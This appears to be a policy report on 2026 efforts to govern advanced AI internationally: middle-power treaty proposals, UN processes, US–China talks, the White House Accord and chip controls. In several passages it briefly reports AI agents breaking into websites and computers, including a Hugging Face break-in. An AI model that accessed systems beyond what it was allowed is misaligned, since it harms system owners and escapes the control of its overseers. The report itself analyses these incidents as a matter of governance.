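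In October the London think tank Chatham House published a paper titled *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* Britain has the technical staff and holds the chair for a year, but to lead this group it would first have to explain why it had not joined at the start.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that societies are losing control over the companies that make AI, not over the technology. He said negotiating a worldwide agreement takes years, while the companies can carry on as before. The EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing European law and the laws against hacking, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Spielkamp thinks prison sentences for company heads or fines in the billions would quickly end the irresponsible behaviour.

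He is right that governments don't need a treaty to prosecute a company whose agents broke into someone's computers. Such penalties might also make developers contain their systems properly, which would prevent more incidents like those so far. They would help less against a disaster that left nobody alive to bring a case, or against a developer in a country that chose not to enforce its laws. Governments could both prosecute companies and sign an agreement, though ministers may find it easier to sign a statement than to prosecute a large employer.

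### A ban, a framework or a common test

The signatories soon had different ideas about what should follow. Albanese's comparison implies a treaty with a firm rule about who may build what. On 26 September Singapore proposed something looser, a UN framework convention on AI safety.

The Canadian think tank CIGI had already proposed a treaty of this kind. In the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, it argues that governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from misuse of AI or loss of control over it unless they cooperate. It gives equal weight to sharing AI's benefits, which it does not expect markets or national policies to distribute fairly. Its case for sharing benefits might attract countries that worry more about missing out on AI than about an AI catastrophe.

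A framework convention would keep its members meeting about one subject, which the AI summits have not done. It could still be slow to produce limits. If governments finished a convention by the end of 2027 and then moved as quickly as the ozone negotiators, they would have their first protocol by the middle of 2030.

The Paris Call of 9 November was more technical. It was partly a follow-up to the September statement, and it cites both that statement and the Security Council's meeting on AI. The first six governments to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, all of which except France had signed the September statement. Four research and civil society organisations, including Bengio's LawZero, also signed, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

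The warnings became stronger. The September signatories wrote of "serious risks", whereas those in Paris named cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over systems that act on their own or pursue the wrong goals. Developers also promised strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. At the AI summits, by contrast, the warnings weakened as the number of countries grew. It may help that the Paris group was small and that most of its members had already reached an agreement together.

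The published versions of the text differ on verification, which shows how much remained unsettled. In the Élysée's version, the signatories list verification among the matters that need immediate results, but the copy on the Canadian prime minister's website lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

### The UN's panel, its Dialogue and a Russian resolution

In a separate process, United Nations members adopted the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact in 2024, which mandated two new AI bodies, according to a UN timeline. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

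In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm. It also published a brief on the loss of human control in time for the launch of the September call, and Guterres welcomed the brief and the call in the same statement, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Leaders unsure whether to sign could therefore cite UN-appointed scientists rather than a campaign group or a company.

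The Dialogue first met in July. Guterres said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion of AI, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*. A forum like this gives small states the say that Mottley wants for them, but it also brings in many governments that don't particularly want limits.

Any state can seek a majority at the UN, and Russia did so with a rival resolution on AI. By a Russian diplomat's account, 79 states voted for it in committee, 57 voted against and 42 abstained. If those figures are right, the resolution won 58 per cent of the votes cast for or against, and had more than twice as many supporters as the September call had in November.

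The two numbers measure different things. An ambassador risks little by voting in committee, and governments often base their vote on who proposed the resolution. General Assembly resolutions also don't normally bind states. But the vote is a warning to advocates who see the UN as a way to bypass the great powers. No single state can block the General Assembly the way one blocked the talks on autonomous weapons, but a determined great power can still propose its own text first. The September group would need many more members to be sure of winning such a contest.

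### The Bridgetown summit

Guterres and Mottley held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados on 23 November. Gill, who helped to organise it, traced the summit to the incidents in which AI models hacked into websites. He also told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that the number of countries mentioning AI in their General Assembly speeches had nearly tripled since 2025.

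Estimates made before the summit ranged from 150 attendees to more than 250, some of them online. The organisers expected ministers from Norway and Finland, company executives, the heads of AI safety institutes, and members of the UN's scientific panel, which held its second meeting alongside the summit. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were due to attend. Military AI was not on the agenda.

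Gill said beforehand that governments would not negotiate an outcome, and no state signed anything in Bridgetown. According to Berliner Zeitung, the closing document came from the two hosts alone and contains no firm promises of money.

In his speech, Guterres gave states a year to work out a shared set of principles for managing AI's risks, open to every country and with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He later made a weaker request, which a government could satisfy by holding one meeting. Speaking to reporters at the end, he said the hosts were calling on states to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

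He listed what the framework should contain:

- shared safety measures and common approaches to testing
- clear standards and basic transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for every country to put these into practice

This is close to what Stubb and Støre had asked for, except that Guterres gave more attention to countries without the means to test anything. According to Gill, high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund to train people and build capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the closing document names no donors. Like the ozone treaty's fund, the fund could also give poorer countries a reason to join an agreement, if it paid only those that had accepted some limits.

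If governments meet the deadline, they will have a framework that Gill described as a structure countries could use to build their own safety systems, rather than a treaty or a regulation. Guterres also said he did not want a single model for everyone. A government could probably keep its present rules and still say that it had joined.

Mottley wanted more than that. She thinks an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and she said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate could rein in the concentration of power. Her demand for compensation resembles Spielkamp's, but unlike him she governs a country, and it is too small to impose that demand on an American company without help from other governments.

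The news agency AFP called international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. Guterres said he would recommend the framework to his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen.

By the end of November, governments had these proposals to choose from.

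| Proposal | Form | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| September call | Political statement | 32 states and the European Commission |
| Albanese's pact | Treaty on the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Proposed by Australia |
| Singapore's convention | UN framework convention | Proposed by Singapore |
| Paris Call | Political declaration | 18 heads of state and government, 11 AI leaders |
| Guterres's framework | Neither a treaty nor a regulation | Appeal by the UN and Barbados |
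| Russia's resolution | UN resolution | 79 votes in committee, by a Russian account |

Having several proposals can help, since a leader who dislikes one may accept another. It can also let a government appear active by backing the weakest. For now, the September group and the Paris group share many members, so the same few foreign ministries will probably have to decide which text to push.

### Whether to open talks before settling the rules

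Stubb, Støre and Guterres all asked governments to start talking and left the rules for later. Advocates disagree about whether this is sensible or evasive.

The complaint predates the September call. When more than 200 public figures asked for AI red lines in 2025, they gave examples of possible prohibitions but said governments should choose their own. They insisted only on a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify them and an independent body to oversee them. Gizmodo's *AI experts urgently call on governments to think about maybe doing something* objected that agreeing on the details is "kinda the hard part".

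These critics have a serious case. A leader who signs a vague call gets the credit at once and may never have to accept a limit. Two governments can also sign the same sentence, mean different things by it, and discover this only after years of talks. For AI, the open questions include how inspectors would check a data centre and at what size a training run becomes dangerous. If nobody can answer these, diplomats will have nothing workable to agree on. MIRI wrote a complete draft partly to show that answers exist.

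People who want talks to start before a treaty is drafted can reply that governments rarely adopt a text that outsiders wrote. Diplomats learn what their counterparts can accept mostly by negotiating with them. A finished draft also gives opponents specific clauses to attack. For example, the articles on military strikes in the two superintelligence treaties might put off a finance minister who would have agreed to inspections. Governments also tend to assign their best technical people to a problem only once negotiations are under way.

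*What exactly would an international AI treaty say?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the pandemic treaty as an example. In March 2021 more than 20 leaders, not including those of the United States or China, published a joint article asking for such a treaty. That December, members of the World Health Organization agreed to negotiate, before deciding what the rules would be or exactly what legal form they would take. They missed their deadline of May 2024 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement a year later by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The United States, which was leaving the organisation, did not take part.

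Both sides can use this as evidence. Governments started without a text and ended with a treaty that nobody voted against, but they postponed the central bargain, in which countries would share samples of dangerous germs and receive some of the resulting vaccines. They moved it to an annex due in May 2026 and decided that the agreement could not open for signature without that annex. The agreement would then still need 60 ratifications. Poorer countries had raised fair access to vaccines from the beginning, so starting early did not make this question, the hardest one, easier to settle.

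It was also slow. The treaty was adopted a little over four years after the leaders' article. At that pace, a treaty growing out of the September call would be ready for adoption around the end of 2030. The earliest median forecast that Scher and colleagues cite for when AI will be able to automate AI research is 2028.

The older treaties suggest that governments can start without a text as long as they agree on what the treaty is for. When Axworthy invited countries to sign a landmine treaty that nobody had written, everyone knew that it would ban antipersonnel mines. The Irish resolution of 1961 stated the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one sentence. The details took more than a year to work out for the landmine treaty and several years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no government could later claim to have misunderstood the aim. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional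 Weapons, by contrast, have spent more than a decade on details without agreeing on whether they want a ban.

By that test, the September call has a basic gap because it doesn't specify what any state or company must refrain from doing. The institution it describes would set standards, help with verification and call meetings. Every government, including governments that want no limits, can support the aim that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

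Governments could add the missing sentence before engineers finish the tools for checking compliance. For example, they might agree that nobody may train a model above a certain size unless foreign inspectors can examine the work, and let negotiators settle the size and the inspection methods. Some of the 32 signatory states would probably refuse to sign that, but Stubb and Støre would then know which ones want a treaty and could begin with those.

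## The United States and China as reluctant states

Stubb and Støre could start with the states that want a treaty, but the United States and China, the two that matter most, have so far preferred to deal with each other. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to set up a way to warn each other about AI accidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in military decisions. They did not agree to limit what a company or an army may build.

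### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

After Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The agreement came two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in cannot have prompted it.

The talks became more specific in September. On the 20th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. They discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Xi came to Washington that week, and both governments then announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz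 (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

Suppose an American company's AI agents broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack. Over a working communication channel, American officials could explain within hours that it was an accident and how they were stopping it. Researcher Christopher LaRoche made a similar case for a hotline in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But a government that had ordered such an attack could send the same message, so the channel would be much more useful if each side could check the other's explanation.

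In mid-November the channel was not yet operating, and the two governments were relying on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026), which cites Reuters. They had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). It was also unclear what counted as an incident.

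Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents met nine days later at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. China's account of that meeting describes no agreed safety mechanism. As of early December, a fourth meeting was still to come, at the G20 summit in Miami.

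### Who said what about Shenzhen

The two governments described the meeting of 19 November differently, and some news reports used wording of their own.

| Source | What the leaders discussed or agreed |
|---|---|
| Bessent | Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not act alone in "major military actions" |
| Trump | Some "joint guardrails", and "moderate regulations for safety purposes" |
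| Chinese government | Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control |
| Some news reports | The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" |

The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. So far only the United States has announced the military commitment. Its account may still be accurate, since governments often publish only the parts of a conversation that suit them.

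The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), which does not explain what they would be. Readers could easily take it to mean a limit on building AI, but nothing in either government's account supports that.

The American term "super intelligence" causes similar confusion. The White House said in September that the presidents had agreed to use it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)), but the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". An agreement about "super intelligence" in the American sense can concern only an ordinary targeting program, not the systems that campaigners want to ban.

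Bessent described the military agreement in two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would cover a drone choosing its target. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", a requirement a general could meet by approving a whole campaign once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

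Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more but is much vaguer. Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, American reluctance helped keep the word "binding" out of the Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons.

### Why Washington holds back

The Trump administration's main fear is losing its AI lead to China. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews (2026), *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*).

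Trump told CBS News in November that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States "in a deep second position". He added that China had no guardrails except whatever Xi says. That is wrong, because China has complex rules on how people use AI, and some Chinese companies are deliberately reducing their models' hacking abilities, as Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) points out.

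The mistake matters because, in the race-or-hold example, a president who is sure his rival will race usually has no reason to hold back. Advocates who brief people around Trump could correct it quite easily. But an American president would most need to know whether China would stop short of building a superintelligence, and its rules on using AI do not show that it would.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him "more leeway" to approve talks, but Chan still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The American officials who negotiated over the bomb in 1946 were in a similar position, with the leeway that came from confidence in their lead but little prospect of a treaty.

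Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Yet after the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on "reasonable regulations", though not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026)).

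These statements are easier to reconcile if he objects to rules from a world body but is willing to discuss modest ones with a rival leader he respects. If so, the UN is a poor place to start with him, and a treaty that the two powers lead together, as in the MIRI draft, has a slightly better chance.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration prefers voluntary promises at home. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

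Officials and companies agreed on dates on 3 December (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)):

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

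The controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", as happened at Hugging Face. In that respect the Accord is more practical than anything governments signed at the AI summits, and it has earlier deadlines. But the companies choose their own auditors, and they have a patchy record of keeping earlier commitments to the White House. The Accord doesn't limit how capable a model may be, and no Chinese developer has signed it.

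The Accord appeals to a president worried about the AI race because he can point to it when foreign leaders ask for safeguards, and it does not oblige American companies to slow down. It might still help a later treaty, because auditors who had spent a year inside American laboratories would know much more about what an inspector can check.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States is also building its own group. On 15 November the State Department announced that the country had signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten signatories belong to Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group that began in December 2025.

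The signatories promise to act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions. They also promise to try to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, power systems and networks that the industry relies on. VOA describes no provision on testing AI models or limiting what they can do.

Several of the partners also want AI oversight. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September, and Australia and Singapore have since proposed treaties. Britain, Israel and Japan have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. No partner has had to choose between the two aims yet, because Washington has not demanded that any of them drop their support for oversight.

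Japan and South Korea, which both matter to the chip supply, have now promised to help Washington secure it. If middle powers tried to put pressure on the United States, the two countries would find it awkward to threaten to interrupt that supply a year after making that promise. But if a future president wanted a treaty, this group could quickly deny chips to countries outside it.

China's foreign ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. The State Department says that Pax Silica is not meant to isolate any one country.

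### Chip controls and trust

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. American rules already restricted direct sales to China, and the new measures are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

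The dispute did not spoil the meeting. Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, and China's account of the talks did not mention chips. Bessent said the two presidents also did not discuss the spying allegations around Nvidia's former chief executive, which China calls groundless.

US chip controls are likely to make verification harder to negotiate. Both draft treaties on superintelligence rely on controlling chips, and the MIRI draft also relies on stopping outsiders from renting them. The United States now uses these tools to stay ahead of China. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to suspect that a treaty based on counting chips was a way to keep China behind, even if it was meant only to prevent a disaster.

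The controls may also be losing value as a bargaining tool. Bessent said Chinese buyers were placing few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If he is right, an offer of better chips would still appeal to Beijing, though the appeal would shrink each year.

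### Why Beijing holds back

China's public position sounds much closer to that of treaty advocates. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for shared rules and technical standards, and said AI should be "always under human control". The leaders who signed the September call used almost the same words, but China did not sign it.

So far, China has given up little by supporting global governance, because nobody has offered it a binding agreement with inspections. It declined to sign the more detailed ministers' statement in Seoul and the text on military AI in Spain, although neither was binding. Its record suggests that it likes general principles but is wary of specific duties, much like the United States at the Delhi summit.

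Distrust of American motives is one reason for China's reluctance. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared falling behind, and that it would keep tightening its controls (Asia Times (2026)). They argued that more restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mainly in the Global South, so it has an alternative to rules made in Washington or Geneva.

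Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that strategic competition between the two countries "cannot be easily changed". He wants to keep domestic politics from controlling the relationship. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said a key measure of success would be whether officials can turn the presidents' agreements into working arrangements. Both seem to expect modest results, though neither was arguing for or against a treaty.

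Chinese companies have their own reason to avoid scrutiny. Chan says they are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" abroad, where they already struggle to win trust. A register of incidents would be harder for them to accept than for OpenAI, which has already disclosed dozens of its own incidents.

### Regulators that answer to the Party

Many treaty designs also assume a kind of regulator that China does not have. A Narrow Path, a plan ControlAI has promoted, would pause work on the most powerful models for 20 years. Each country would set up an agency that is adequately independent of political decisions and can halt training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

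Chinese regulators answer to the government and the Communist Party, and they tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns, when political leaders want results. Regulators could hardly shut down a project that those leaders had decided to protect.

Local officials are a second difficulty, because they may shield a company that brings them growth and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. A provincial government proud of its AI laboratory might evade a limit on training in the same way, even if Xi meant to keep the agreement.

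A treaty could require competent regulators and outside inspection instead of regulators' independence. There is a precedent in China's civil nuclear industry. The agencies that supervise it are part of Party-led ministries, but they have competent staff, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check some of their work. Independence is not guaranteed in Washington either. When reporters asked about disagreements over chip rules, Bessent said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

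But outside inspection makes the treaty harder to accept in another way, because the less other countries trust a national regulator, the closer their own inspectors have to get to the secrets of the companies it regulates.

### Leicht's case that a treaty has no sponsor

The cost of revealing secrets is central to the argument that Anton Leicht, a critic of the middle-power approach, makes in an essay written before the incidents of 2026. As Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, sees it, no large AI power has a reason to propose terms that the others could accept. His argument has six premises:

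1. **The United States needs little from other countries on AI.** If it wanted stricter rules, it could pass them at home. What it wants from allies is mostly something else, such as manufacturing, military bases or help with export controls.
2. **China cannot lead instead.** Washington would not join a Chinese proposal and would distrust countries that did, which might cost them access to American chips and models.
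3. **Verification costs the great powers too much.** Inspectors would need access to models, or to how companies train them, and both governments increasingly guard these as strategic secrets.
4. **Middle powers have neither leverage nor superior knowledge.** The great powers may also see their proposals as an attempt to catch up.
5. **Governments disagree about how much AI matters.** They will therefore not pay the same price for an agreement.
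6. **AI changes faster than diplomats can work.** Each time a government discovers a new danger or benefit, it will want to reopen the bargain.

For the fifth premise, he cites an American plan that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips. He thinks India and the European Union should have fought hard over their places, but they hardly reacted. For the sixth, he cites the EU's AI Act, which began as technical regulation and almost failed once senior politicians took an interest.

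He concludes that agreements will come only after a shock, and that each will deal with one narrow problem. His examples are the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Britain and the United States accepted once the naval race had become too expensive or unnecessary for them. He advises experts to prepare short proposals that leaders could adopt in parts at a late-night crisis meeting.

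### How the argument looks after 2026

The events of 2026 mostly support the third premise. Neither the incident channel nor the promise about military decisions requires either country to let inspectors in. Advocates reply that limits on very large training runs need less access than Leicht supposes, because inspectors could check chips and power use without seeing a model's weights. That would make inspections less intrusive, but China would still have to reveal how many chips it has and where they are.

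The first premise looks weaker than it did. Bessent says that Chinese models are dangerous and that "any" AI-based attack comes from them, though the Hugging Face break-in disproves the second claim. An American law cannot control a model in China, so Washington does want something from Beijing on AI, even if only a quick warning.

The evidence on the second and fourth premises is mixed. China found 28 partners in July, so fear of Washington did not deter everyone. Middle powers learned a lot in 2026, but the Finnish-Norwegian call gave them no obvious leverage. Bessent and He were already discussing incident warnings the day before the call came out, so the call cannot have prompted those discussions.

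Leicht had doubted that a "wake-up call" would change much. The Hugging Face break-in changed what many leaders asked for, but it did not persuade Trump or Xi to offer limits. The channel they announced two months later is narrow and deals with the kind of accident that had just happened, which is close to what Leicht predicted.

Treaty advocates disagree with Leicht mainly about whether incentives can change. Leicht largely takes leaders' current beliefs about AI as given, while MIRI thinks a frightening event could change them quickly. Both think somebody should write the text beforehand, but Leicht wants a few short measures, while MIRI has drafted a whole treaty.

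Leicht's approach depends on governments having time to react. It works for cyberattacks, and perhaps for a pathogen, because governments would survive the first disaster and could prevent the next. But they may have no chance to respond if the first serious failure is a superintelligence that nobody can control. Anyone who thinks that likely has to try for a treaty in advance, however poor the odds, while Leicht's plan is the better use of effort for those who think it remote.

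### What outsiders can threaten or offer

Other countries have some influence over both the United States and China, but there is very little evidence that they can use it to obtain limits on AI.

| Lever | Who holds it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| **Over the United States** | | |
| Chip machines, manufacturing and memory | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | No holder has used it to demand limits on AI |
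| Access to markets | The European Union and other large buyers | Leicht thinks Washington has had some success in resisting the EU's AI Act |
| Rare earths, which industry needs for magnets and electronics | China | Helped to bring about a trade truce, but no limits on AI |
| **Over China** | | |
| Advanced chips and rented computing | The United States and its partners | Has restricted supply, but encouraged China to make its own |
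| Customers and reputation abroad | Countries that use Chinese models | Some firms have reduced their models' hacking abilities, for reasons that are unclear |

China's 2025 restrictions on rare earth exports are the best evidence that pressure can change US policy. The two governments agreed to a truce that October, and its current extension lasts until 10 January 2027. But China used the pressure to win relief from American trade measures, and has shown no sign of using it to get a treaty on AI.

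Money, trade threats and concern for its reputation probably helped bring China into the ozone and non-proliferation treaties, but neither treaty required it to give up much. A limit on AI training would require it to give up more, in a field that its leaders consider vital.

Allies may do better by bargaining than by threatening. Leicht's first premise includes a list of what Washington wants from them, and the nine partners in the San Francisco Declaration have just promised some of it. They could have asked for something in return, such as early access for their own testers or a part in the incident channel. The declaration's announced aims include nothing of the kind, but the partners can still ask when they put the declaration into practice.

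Neutral countries could also make verification easier by providing inspectors. An American company would probably accept a Swiss inspector more readily than a Chinese one, and Chinese companies might also prefer a neutral inspector. Companies in both countries would still worry about leaks, and neither government has publicly asked for such help. Switzerland hosts the next AI summit in 2027 and could use it to offer trained inspectors before either country has agreed to admit them.
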